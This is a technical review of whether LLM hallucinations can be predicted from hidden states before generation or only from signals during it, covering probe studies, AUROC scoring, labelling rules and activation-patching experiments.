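# Predicting hallucination in language models: signals in the prompt compared with signals during generation

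## How a model moves from prompt to answer, and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. A fluent statement by such a model is usually called a hallucination if it is false or if the documents supplied to the model do not support it. There is no agreed definition beyond that. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 competing frameworks, then includes every error a model makes. Many experiments on the subject also count any wrong answer, which is convenient but loose, because even a slip in arithmetic becomes a hallucination.

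Researchers have built many detectors that try to flag these errors. Most examine the finished answer. Others use the numbers inside the model after it has processed the question but before it has written anything. Researchers disagree about how well they can predict errors from those early numbers, compared with signals that appear once the model starts answering.

### From the question to the first token

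In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) gave a small model the unfinished sentence "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" to continue. The right answer is Naypyidaw. A tempting wrong answer is Yangon, the largest city and the former capital.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Capital" is probably one token, while a rare name like "Naypyidaw" usually takes several. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds to the vector twice. An attention step adds information from the token's own position and earlier ones, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the result and adds its output. The vector for one token at one layer is called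 a hidden state. Akarlar's model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per vector, so a seven-token question gives a detector 196 hidden states, or about 300,000 numbers, to use before the answer starts.

Attention runs only backwards. The hidden states of "capital" cannot reflect "Myanmar", because "Myanmar" comes later. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and this makes it the natural place to look for a signal about the question as a whole. (In a chat system, the last prompt token is usually a formatting marker that opens the model's turn, and not the question mark.)

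Since the whole question is available from the start, the model can process all its tokens together in a single pass, called prefill. During the next stage, called decoding, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each chosen token becomes input for the next step, until the model produces a special end token.

The boundary between the two phases is thinner than the names suggest. To get the first answer token, the model takes the last prompt token's hidden state at the final layer, $h_L$, and converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

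$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. So the probabilities for the first answer token exist at the end of prefill, before a token is chosen. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens.

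Engineers who build serving systems include the first output token in prefill. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025), for example, ends prefill when the model produces that token. Hallucination researchers draw the line just before the model chooses it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) call this point "position zero", when the model has processed the prompt but produced no answer token. They also argue that methods based on output confidence cannot work there. This is true of their own confidence measure, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. It is not true of methods that use only the first token's probabilities, because those are available at position zero, as the hidden states are.

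The first decoding step adds only the choice of a token. When Akarlar ran the same prompt many times, the probabilities at the first step were identical in every run (as they must be), and the runs diverged only after the first token was sampled. Greedy decoding involves no sampling, so the prompt determines the entire answer, apart from small numerical noise in the hardware. The open question in that setting is whether a classifier that needs little compute can predict after prefill whether the answer will be correct, without running the remaining steps.

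The first token may also carry little information. If the response starts "The capital of Myanmar is", then "The" is the same whether the model goes on to name Naypyidaw or Yangon. The difference appears at what we can call the commitment step, where the model emits the first token of the answer itself.

### Where a detector can read

Suppose the model answers, "The capital of Myanmar is Yangon, a busy port city." The table lists the main places where a detector can take a reading.

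| Position | In the example | What is available there |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's tokens | "What is the capital of Myanmar?" | Hidden states of the question |
| Last prompt token | The question mark, or a formatting marker after it | A hidden state that reflects the whole prompt; probabilities of the first answer token |
| First answer token | "The" | One choice, and the hidden states that follow from it |
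| Token that names the answer | "Yangon" | The claim itself |
| End of the answer | The final full stop | The complete answer |

The names for these positions vary between papers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, call the last prompt token the "token before generating" and the end of the answer the "second last token", because the end marker still follows it. Orgad and colleagues introduced reading at the exact answer tokens, such as "Yangon". They define these as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what comes afterwards. They use another language model to find these tokens, an extra step that the other positions do not need.

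The hidden state at "Yangon" comes from processing "Yangon" as input, but the probabilities that led to "Yangon" came from the hidden state at "is", one token earlier. A detector that reads the hidden state at "is" therefore runs just before the claim, and one that reads it at "Yangon" runs just after. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tests both positions.

A pre-generation detector uses only the information available after prefill and before the model chooses the first answer token. A generation-time signal is one that exists only once the model has produced answer tokens. A post-generation detector works from the completed answer and can use every generation-time signal.

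Some of these signals come from the model's output probabilities rather than its hidden states. The simplest is the probability of each chosen token. A low value suggests that the model was close to writing something else. Token-level entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Both measures mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. For example, a model may split its probability between starting with "It's" and "The" even when it would name the same city either way.

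Semantic entropy is an attempt to fix this. As Kossen and colleagues describe it, the method samples several answers to the same question (typically ten), groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k p(C_k)\,\log p(C_k)$$

where $p(C_k)$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If seven of ten answers name Yangon and three name Naypyidaw, $H$ is about 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero. Ten answers of Yangon also give zero, so the method misses an error that the model makes every time. It is expensive too, since it needs ten answers where the user wanted one.

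### Four kinds of case

The Myanmar error is a case of wrong recall. The question is sound, the fact is well documented, and the model produces something else.

Other prompts are themselves the source of the problem. Some of Akarlar's mention an invented entity, as in "The Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics describes". No such effect exists, so any confident description is fabricated. Others contain a false premise, as in "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,". A truthful continuation has to contradict the prompt, which is difficult for a program that continues text.

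The remaining kind is an answer that departs from a supplied document, which was the subject of much of the older research on hallucination. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the document. In their example, a news text reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the document neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark about Chinese vaccine trials in the summary of a text that never mentions China. Because such an addition may be true, they distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the document) from factuality (agreement with the world).

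If a prompt contains an invented entity or a false premise, a detector might catch the flaw without any information about the answer. In the vaccine summary, the prompt has no flaw, and the error appears only when the model writes the wrong year. The mix of these cases in a test set can therefore bias a comparison of prompt signals and generation signals before anyone trains a detector.

### Probes and labels

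Most of the detectors that read hidden states are linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes one hidden state $h$ and returns a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state of two numbers, $h = (0.5, -1.2)$, weights $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.7$, the total is $1.0 + 1.2 - 0.7 = 1.5$. The sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the probe's estimate of the chance of a wrong answer is 82%. A real probe for Akarlar's model would have 1,537 adjustable numbers, compared with 1.5 billion in the model itself.

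To train a probe, researchers run the model on thousands of questions, store the hidden states, mark each answer as right or wrong, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the output matches the marks as closely as possible. The language model does not change. They usually try several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out questions. An attention probe can use the whole prompt. It learns how much weight to give each prompt token, averages the hidden states with those weights, and applies the same formula to the average. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) uses this design.

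A probe's quality depends on its labels, which are assigned by automatic rules because there are thousands of answers to check. Roy and colleagues require an exact match with the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. This rule marks "The capital is Naypyidaw" as wrong because the reference is just "Naypyidaw". For short trivia questions, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, use substring matching, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. That includes the full sentence, but it would also include "Yangon, not Naypyidaw". Both rules reject the alternative spelling "Nay Pyi Taw" unless the reference list includes it. Miftakhova and Zaytsev accept an answer if it contains the reference, or if its wording overlaps strongly with the reference and a separate model judges the two similar in meaning.

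Matching is unreliable for longer answers. Kossen and colleagues score short answers by word overlap but have GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judge sentence-length ones against the reference. A judge model handles paraphrase better but also makes mistakes. Automatic scoring is also harder in languages other than English. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) includes several answers that its automatic rule marked as hallucinations but human readers found correct. Refusals also add noise, because "I don't know" fails every matching rule but is hardly a hallucination. Orgad and colleagues drop such cases.

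Most studies label one answer per question. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample ten answers and train their probe on the share that are wrong, so it learns to predict the prompt's hallucination risk (the probability that a sampled answer is wrong) rather than whether one particular answer is wrong.

### AUROC

Nearly all these studies report the same metric, AUROC (or AUC or ROC-AUC). It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly picked wrong answer a higher score than a randomly picked right one.

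Suppose a probe scores six answers. The three wrong ones get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three right ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Miftakhova and Zaytsev, among others, multiply the AUROC by 100, so a value they report as 80 is 0.80 on this scale.

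AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores in the example would leave it at 0.89, even though the scores would be quite different as probabilities. So a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of error. It also does not determine which cut-off to use. With a cut-off of 0.5, this probe catches two of the three wrong answers and raises one false alarm. With a cut-off of 0.35, it catches all three, still with one false alarm.

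Scores are also less reliable when the sample is small. With six answers, one reversed pair moves the score by 0.11. Roy and colleagues used 500 questions, while Mrykhin and Malykh tested on 17,944 from the same trivia collection. A gap of 0.02 between two detectors is much weaker evidence of a real difference with 500 questions than with 17,944.

### The question and three views

Researchers disagree about what the hidden states after prefill already show about the coming answer. One view is that these states reflect whether the model has the fact it needs, so a probe can flag the Myanmar question before the answer begins. Another is that hallucination is decided during generation. The same prompt may lead to Naypyidaw on one run and Yangon on the next, and Akarlar argues that the model commits to one path or the other almost as soon as it starts to write. A third view, close to that of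 Miftakhova and Zaytsev, is that the prompt determines how likely a hallucination is, but generation determines whether one occurs, so a prompt detector can estimate how often the model will get Myanmar wrong but cannot identify the runs in which it does. A common claim is that generation-time signals work better, and the three views differ on how large that advantage should be and on which tasks it should appear.

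## The view that the risk can already be read in the prompt

The first of the three views starts from how a model recalls a fact. To answer "What is the capital of Myanmar?", the model has to draw on what it learned in training, and that recall begins during prefill. Once the last prompt token has passed through all the layers, the hidden states hold whatever the model associates with Myanmar. If that is very little, the lack should be detectable in those states. A probe would not need the right answer, only a way to distinguish questions that call up a lot of relevant material from questions that call up almost none.

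Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the model's answer, which gives the view some extra support. But only experiments can show whether a small classifier can detect the risk of hallucination from the prompt, and the results depend a good deal on which questions are used and what the classifier is compared with.

### From "I know" scores to probes

The idea goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which a group at Anthropic trained models to produce a score called P(IK), short for "probability that I know". The score estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, without reference to any proposed answer, so one minus P(IK) estimates the prompt's hallucination risk. To get the labels, the group sampled 30 answers to each training question and checked them. If 20 were right, the question entered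 the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the opposite label, which pushes the score towards two thirds.

The scores worked well on questions similar to the training data and partly carried over to other tasks, but there they were badly calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.7 did not correspond to 70% correct answers. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document with the relevant facts or a hint for solving a maths problem. This supports the view, because a score that only recognized hard topics would probably not rise when the prompt included such help. Kadavath and colleagues also tested P(True), for which the model proposes an answer and then estimates whether it is right. They studied it as a separate ability, not as an alternative to P(IK).

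*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces KEEN, a probe that uses only the model's hidden states for an entity's name, such as "Napoleon" or "Empire State Building", without needing a question. It is trained to predict the model's accuracy on a set of questions about that entity. Its scores correlated with this accuracy and with the factuality of longer texts the model wrote about the entity. Another version of KEEN used the tokens that each hidden state would favour if the model converted it straight into output probabilities. That version performed equally well and identified a small set of tokens that indicate where the model has more or less knowledge.

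KEEN gives each entity one score, so every question about Myanmar gets the same score. If a model has learned the country's currency but gets its capital wrong, KEEN cannot distinguish the two cases. It therefore cannot match a generation-time signal on individual answers.

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) returned to whole queries and tested many more tasks. They trained a probe on the last token of the query to predict both whether the query appeared in the model's training data and the degree of hallucination in the model's response. Over 15 kinds of text generation, the probe predicted hallucination with an average accuracy of about 84%. The result on training data supports only one step of the argument, that hidden states differ between familiar and unfamiliar text. Familiarity does not guarantee a correct answer, since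 a model may have seen the sentence "Yangon is the largest city in Myanmar" thousands of times and still name the wrong capital.

### What happens when a model recognizes a name

Gottesman and Geva built KEEN on earlier research into how models store facts. As an entity's tokens pass through the layers, their hidden states gain information about many of the entity's attributes, which a linear function can often extract. A middle layer's hidden state at the token "Myanmar" might already contain information about Asia, the Burmese language and Yangon. The hidden state for a name that was rare in the training data would contain much less.

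A probe can show that a pattern in the hidden states tends to accompany errors, but researchers have to find the pattern and change it to show that the model uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and many features match a recognizable concept.

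Researchers sorted the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some of the model's internal features were active on known names of every type, and others on unknown ones. When the researchers artificially strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the chat model refused to answer questions about entities it could normally describe. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent attributes for entities it would otherwise have declined to answer questions about. The features interfere with the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the last token of the prompt, which likely explains the effect.

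The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have reused a distinction already present in the base model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model therefore names Michael Jordan's sport when asked, but it declines to answer about "Michael Batkin" because the name is invented and nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers intervened on these features during the Batkin question, the model answered that he plays chess.

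The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. On their account, his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, so the model produced a plausible title even though it could not recall any of his papers.

This is the best available explanation of how a hallucination could begin in the prompt, and it fits invented entities well. In the prompt "The Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics describes", the invented name should activate the unknown-entity features before the model writes anything, and a detector could pick up that activation.

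Recognition works less well as a signal for the Myanmar question. The country is familiar, so the known-entity features should be active whether the model goes on to write Naypyidaw or Yangon. The model also recognized Karpathy's name and still gave a false answer. A detector that relied only on recognition would pass both questions as safe. To catch these errors, a probe would have to find something more specific, such as a weak link between Myanmar and its capital. Both studies were designed to explain when a model declines to answer, not to test for such a link or to compare prompt signals with generation-time signals.

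### Probes on ordinary questions

Most questions people ask a model are about real things, so the view also needs evidence from ordinary question sets, much of which comes from two studies.

In *FactCheckmate*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) tested Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the outputs of the feed-forward networks at one layer, because many researchers regard these networks as the model's store of facts. They pooled these outputs over the question's tokens (by taking the average, the maximum or just the last token) and passed the result to a two-layer classifier. The questions came from Natural Questions (real search queries that Wikipedia can answer), the exam collection MMLU, medical entrance exams and school maths problems. An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not exactly match the reference. They balanced the data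 so that half the answers were wrong and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The headline accuracy before decoding is over 70%, but some results are lower. On Natural Questions, accuracy is between 70% and 79% for most models. It falls to 66.0% for Llama-2-7B on the maths problems and 67.6% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the medical questions. On MMLU it is mostly above 90%, which is suspiciously high. The researchers turned this multiple-choice test into open questions by pairing each question with its correct answer. A question that begins "Which of the following" may be impossible to answer without its options, and a classifier could learn to spot that wording.

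Alnuhait and colleagues compared their question-only classifier with a second one trained on the hidden states of both the question and the answer, using the same answers for both. They treated the second classifier as an estimate of the best achievable score. On Natural Questions, adding the answer raised accuracy from 72.5% to 73.3% for Mistral-7B and from 74.5% to 83.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the maths problems, the question-only classifier was sometimes more accurate, for example by 80.4% to 76.4% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second classifier has all the information that the first one has, so it should in principle do at least as well. Its lower score is probably noise or the result of pooling over extra tokens, which dilutes the signal. In either case, the second classifier is a poor estimate of the best achievable score.

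They also removed the last three tokens of each question. The classifier's accuracy for Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions fell from 71.8% to 65.7%, still well above chance. They conclude that the risk is often visible before the model has finished processing the question. This fits the argument about entities when the name comes early, but the maths results are harder to explain this way. What to calculate usually comes at the end of a maths problem, yet removing the last three tokens left accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged at 74.3%. The classifier probably relied more on the general look of the problem than on any missing fact.

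Alnuhait and colleagues also considered whether the classifier only sorts questions by difficulty. Using Llama-2-7B and the medical questions, they trained it on word embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. Accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 72.9% for the hidden states. This shows that the individual words are not enough in this setting. But the layers could easily work out difficulty from the whole sentence, so the control does not rule out difficulty as the explanation.

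Accuracy in the study was lowest when one classifier covered several question sets. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 91.9% to 69.1% on MMLU and from 72.9% to 59.3% on the medical questions. When the combined classifier also had access to the answer, it reached 82.1% and 75.4%. The answer therefore improved the combined classifier a lot, though it added little when each question set had its own classifier. Real users ask a mix of questions, so the combined classifier is closer to actual use.

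*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first titled *HALT*) uses a stronger probe. By default, the probe is a small transformer that takes as input one layer's hidden states for all the question's tokens. It has between 4 and 30 million parameters, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter language model but far more than the few thousand that a linear probe on the same hidden states would have. If a probe this large succeeds, it shows that the risk can be computed from the hidden states, but not that it is encoded there in a simple form.

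The datasets were also larger, with up to 99,000 questions each. Three contain open questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions), and the fourth, MMLU-Pro, contains harder multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Each of three models gave one answer per question, and GPT-4o judged whether it was correct. Predictions based on the question alone had AUROCs ranging from 0.71 for Llama 2 on MMLU-Pro to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA.

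How good this looks depends on the competitor:

- The same kind of probe with access to the answer tokens did better in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by between 0.012 and 0.069.
- Semantic entropy, which needs several complete answers, did worse than the question-only probe in 11 of the 12. The exception was Llama 2 on MMLU-Pro.
- HaloScope, an earlier method that trains a classifier on hidden states without correctness labels, did worse in eight of the 12 when applied to the answers.

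The second comparison is probably the best result for this view, since it contradicts the idea that generation-time signals always do better. It is a little unfair to semantic entropy, which uses no training labels, while the probe was trained on thousands of them. The third comparison also needs caution, because HaloScope scores 85.84 out of 100 on Natural Questions and 77.56 on MMLU-Pro for both Qwen and Gemma. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same pair of scores to two decimal places, so there may be a copying error.

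Bhatnagar and colleagues reported better transfer between datasets than FactCheckmate did. When they trained the question-only probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88. With the answer included, the range was 0.75 to 0.93.

They argue that the middle layers are the best place to look, because the last few layers discard confidence signals that the model does not need for choosing the next token. In Qwen2.5-7B, performance on WebQuestions peaks around layer 20 of 28, with an AUROC of 0.877. The question-only probe reaches only 0.840 on the same questions, so the curve seems to describe the probe that also reads the answer. It is therefore little evidence of where the risk shows in the prompt.

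Bhatnagar and colleagues think a question-only probe can detect errors that come from missing knowledge, but not errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning. Excluding false training data makes sense, since a model that learned a wrong fact thoroughly should process the question in much the same way as one that learned the right fact. But they did not sort the errors in their data by cause, and one of their results casts some doubt on excluding faulty reasoning. MMLU-Pro often requires several steps of reasoning, and the probe still reached 0.82 there for Qwen. Perhaps most of those errors do come from missing knowledge, or perhaps the probe responds to how difficult a question is, whatever makes it difficult.

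### Questions about images

The highest scores come from models that take an image along with the question. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) ran eight of these vision-language models on 10,000 image-question pairs from six existing benchmarks. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference and labelled the answer as hallucinated or not. In a sample of 200, its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time.

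A vision-language model runs the image through a vision encoder, which turns patches of the image into vectors. A further step converts these into image tokens, which the language model processes together with the question. Kogilathota and colleagues trained separate probes, each a small network with three hidden layers, at three places along this path. The first uses the average output of the vision encoder, which the question has not yet influenced. The second uses the hidden state of the last image token inside the language model, and the third uses the hidden state of the final question token, which reflects both the image and the question. The table gives the AUROC at each place, using the final layer for the two kinds of token, followed by the best result for the question token across the five layers they tried.

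| Model | Vision encoder | Last image token | Last question token | Question token, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 | 0.935 (final) |
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 | 0.937 (halfway) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 | 0.922 (three quarters) |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 | 0.931 (three quarters) |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.905 (three quarters) |
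| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 | 0.927 (three quarters) |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.926 (halfway) |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.672 (first) |

In seven of the eight models, the last question token is clearly the best place to look for signs of hallucination. The scores for the vision encoder are lower, but they show that some images are risky whatever the question. For Qwen2.5-VL, the image alone gives a score of 0.787. Kogilathota and colleagues hypothesize that models differ in where they connect language to the picture. Errors of perception should show up in the vision encoder if a model does more of that work there, and later if it does more when it combines the image with the text. FastVLM is an exception that they cannot fully explain. Its question token carries little signal at any depth, and its best result, 0.709, comes from an image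 token halfway through.

Models also differ in how early the signal appears. In Gemma3, the AUROC at the question token rises from 0.72 at the first layer to 0.81, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.93 at later layers. LLaVA-Next and SmolVLM2 start at 0.50, which is chance level, and pass 0.84 a quarter of the way through the layers. Phi4-VL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL already reach about 0.86 at the first layer. The model has hardly begun to process the question at that depth, so such a high score probably reflects something superficial, such as the type of question.

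Another reason to be careful with the 0.93 is that about two thirds of the questions call for a yes or a no, so the first answer token will usually be the whole answer. The probe reads the same hidden state that produces the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so it can already detect which answer is coming and how probable it is. For these questions, a prompt signal is almost the same as a generation-time signal. The result would be stronger evidence if it held for the 2,008 open-ended questions alone, but Kogilathota and colleagues do not break the scores down by answer format.

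*HALP* also did not test any detector that reads the answer. It therefore supports the claim that a good deal of the risk can be read before generation begins, but it cannot show how much reading the answer would have added.

Averaged over the eight models, the probe at the question token reaches 0.86 for questions about visible attributes such as colour, number or state, but only 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity, which require the model to recognize celebrities, landmarks and artworks. These questions depend most on stored facts, so under the argument about missing knowledge, the warning should be clearest for them. The models also hallucinated on 21% of them, about three times as often as on questions about attributes.

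## The view that hallucination is decided during generation

A model can recognize the name "Myanmar" and still name the wrong capital, which is some evidence against the idea that the error can be predicted from the prompt. If hallucination is decided during generation, the model settles on Naypyidaw or Yangon only as it writes. A detector that reads only the prompt would run before the model has chosen an answer, so a better probe would not help.

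### One prompt, right and wrong answers

The most direct evidence comes from Akarlar, who wrote 61 prompts that tend to cause hallucinations and had Qwen2.5-1.5B continue each one 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. A matching rule classified each continuation as right, wrong or neither. Akarlar calls a prompt "bifurcating" if it produces at least two right and at least two wrong continuations, and 27 of the 61 prompts did.

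| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Divided | Example | Right / wrong / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 14 | 12 | "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," | 10 / 10 / 0 |
| Invented entity | 22 | 8 | "The Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics describes" | 6 / 14 / 0 |
| Fact | 14 | 4 | "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" | 3 / 17 / 0 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | "Calculate: 47 × 23 =" | 7 / 5 / 8 |
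| Common misconception | 3 | 1 | "Everyone says that the Great Wall..." | 14 / 5 / 1 |
| Several steps of reasoning | 4 | 0 | "The language spoken in Brazil is" | 20 / 0 / 0 |

(Akarlar's summary lists 13 divided false-premise prompts, but the full results show 12, which is the number that fits the total of 27.)

No pre-generation detector can separate right from wrong answers to a divided prompt, however much training data it has. The Amazon prompt gave ten right and ten wrong continuations from the same hidden states. A prompt detector has to give all 20 the same score, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and its AUROC on that prompt is 0.5. A signal measured during generation can at least differ between the runs.

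The limit applies only when the model samples, because greedy decoding gives each prompt a single continuation. Akarlar picked prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, so 27 out of 61 is not an estimate of how often ordinary questions produce both correct and hallucinated answers.

The prompt also strongly influenced how the runs divided. All four factual prompts whose runs divided ask for the capital of a country whose largest city is not the capital (Myanmar, Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Ivory Coast), so each has a famous wrong answer. The model got Kazakhstan right in 13 of 20 runs, but Myanmar in only three. Some invented entities, such as the Battle of Thornfield, led to a fabrication in all 20 runs, so nothing that varied during generation changed whether the model hallucinated.

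Akarlar also looked at when the right and wrong runs separate. For 25 of the divided prompts, Akarlar averaged the next-token probabilities at each step over the right runs and over the wrong runs, then compared the two averages using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The divergence was zero before the first token. It passed the threshold of 0.5 after one token for 23 of the prompts and after two tokens for the other two, which were both arithmetic. Akarlar bases the argument for an almost immediate commitment on this jump.

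The zero is guaranteed because every run of a prompt starts from the same hidden states. Those states could still carry information about the risk, but finding it requires comparing different prompts, such as Myanmar (17 wrong out of 20) and Kazakhstan (four wrong). Akarlar trained a probe to do this, and it predicted the share of wrong answers fairly well.

The jump after the first token is also less informative than it looks, because once one run has started writing "Naypyidaw" and another "Yangon", the model will predict different next tokens simply because the preceding words differ. The first token of a city name does fix the answer, but two runs can also open with different words and both still get the facts right or wrong. The right and wrong continuations that Akarlar prints for the Amazon prompt both start with "it", so the first token cannot have made the difference in that pair.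 A better test would be to fix the opening tokens, sample the rest many times, and measure how often the answer is right.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took an answer the model had written, including its reasoning, and at each token position swapped in the alternative tokens that had a reasonable probability. They then sampled new endings from each alternative. Weighted by probability, these endings show how likely each final answer still is at that point in the text.

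On one question from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the most likely final answer was at first the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney. At token 34, the probability suddenly concentrated on a wrong answer, Mia Sara. A prompt detector that estimated hallucination risk perfectly might well have rated this question safe, and a warning would have been possible only partway through the reasoning. Bigelow and colleagues found similar sudden changes in many answers, some at punctuation marks or spaces.

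The original answer in this example came from greedy decoding, so in principle the prompt also determined the mistake at token 34, but it is hard to imagine a small probe predicting that in advance. Written-out reasoning also leaves much more room for a late change than an answer of one or two words does.

### Swapping hidden states between runs

The fact that runs separate does not show what keeps them apart. Akarlar investigated this with activation patching, which copies part of one run into another. With the Myanmar prompt, it would work like this:

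1. Sample the prompt until there is one right and one wrong continuation, and store the hidden states of both runs at all 28 layers and every generation step.
2. Start the wrong run again and pause it at a chosen layer, just after the first generated token has become input.
3. Replace the hidden state of that token with the stored one from the right run, taken from the same layer and step.
4. Let the model finish its answer from there, and check whether it is now right.

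The same procedure in the other direction tests whether a hidden state from a wrong run makes a correct run go wrong. Akarlar used eight of the divided prompts with three trials each, giving 24 trials per layer and direction.

Patching made right answers wrong much more often than it made wrong answers right. At the most effective layer, patching in a state from a wrong run turned 87.5% of right answers wrong (21 of 24). Patching in a state from a right run corrected 33.3% of wrong answers at its best layer (8 of 24). Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again without patching, 10.4% of the answers were right. Patching in a state from a right run of a different prompt gave 12.5%, as did a state from another wrong run of the same prompt. Correction therefore seems to depend on using a state from a right run of that particular prompt, though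 the evidence is borderline (p = 0.056 against the different-prompt control).

Akarlar describes a hallucination as an attractor basin, a term from dynamical systems for a region that is easy to enter and hard to leave. In a preliminary experiment consistent with this description, Akarlar found a direction in the hidden states that correlated with hallucination and removed it during generation, but the signal returned within two or three steps. On this account, hallucination results largely from an unlucky first step from which the model rarely recovers.

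The main problem is that the 10.4% baseline is the rate at which fresh samples are right, which is the proper comparison for correction but not for corruption. Corruption should be compared with the rate at which fresh samples are wrong, which Akarlar does not report. If only 10.4% are right, as many as 89.6% could be wrong, so the 87.5% corruption rate may be no higher than the rate from resampling. Over all 27 divided prompts, about a third of the original samples were right, so the eight prompts used for patching seem to have produced mostly wrong answers even before patching. Any disturbance to a right run might then send the model back to its usual answer. Patching a right run with a state from another right run would show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone, but the experiment did not include that control.

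The asymmetry, even if it is real, could arise without a valley. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a state from a good run into a bad one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a bad run into a good one tests whether the original state was necessary to maintain it. If a right answer depends on several things at once, spoiling one of them is enough to lose the answer, but restoring one is rarely enough to get it back.

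The results are also noisy. Akarlar reports the correction rate for a single patch at layer 20 in four places, as 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. The corruption rate for the same layer and step is 87.5% in one experiment and 58.3% in another. The evidence that correction takes sustained effort is a rise from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four, which is no larger than the spread between the four rates reported for one step.

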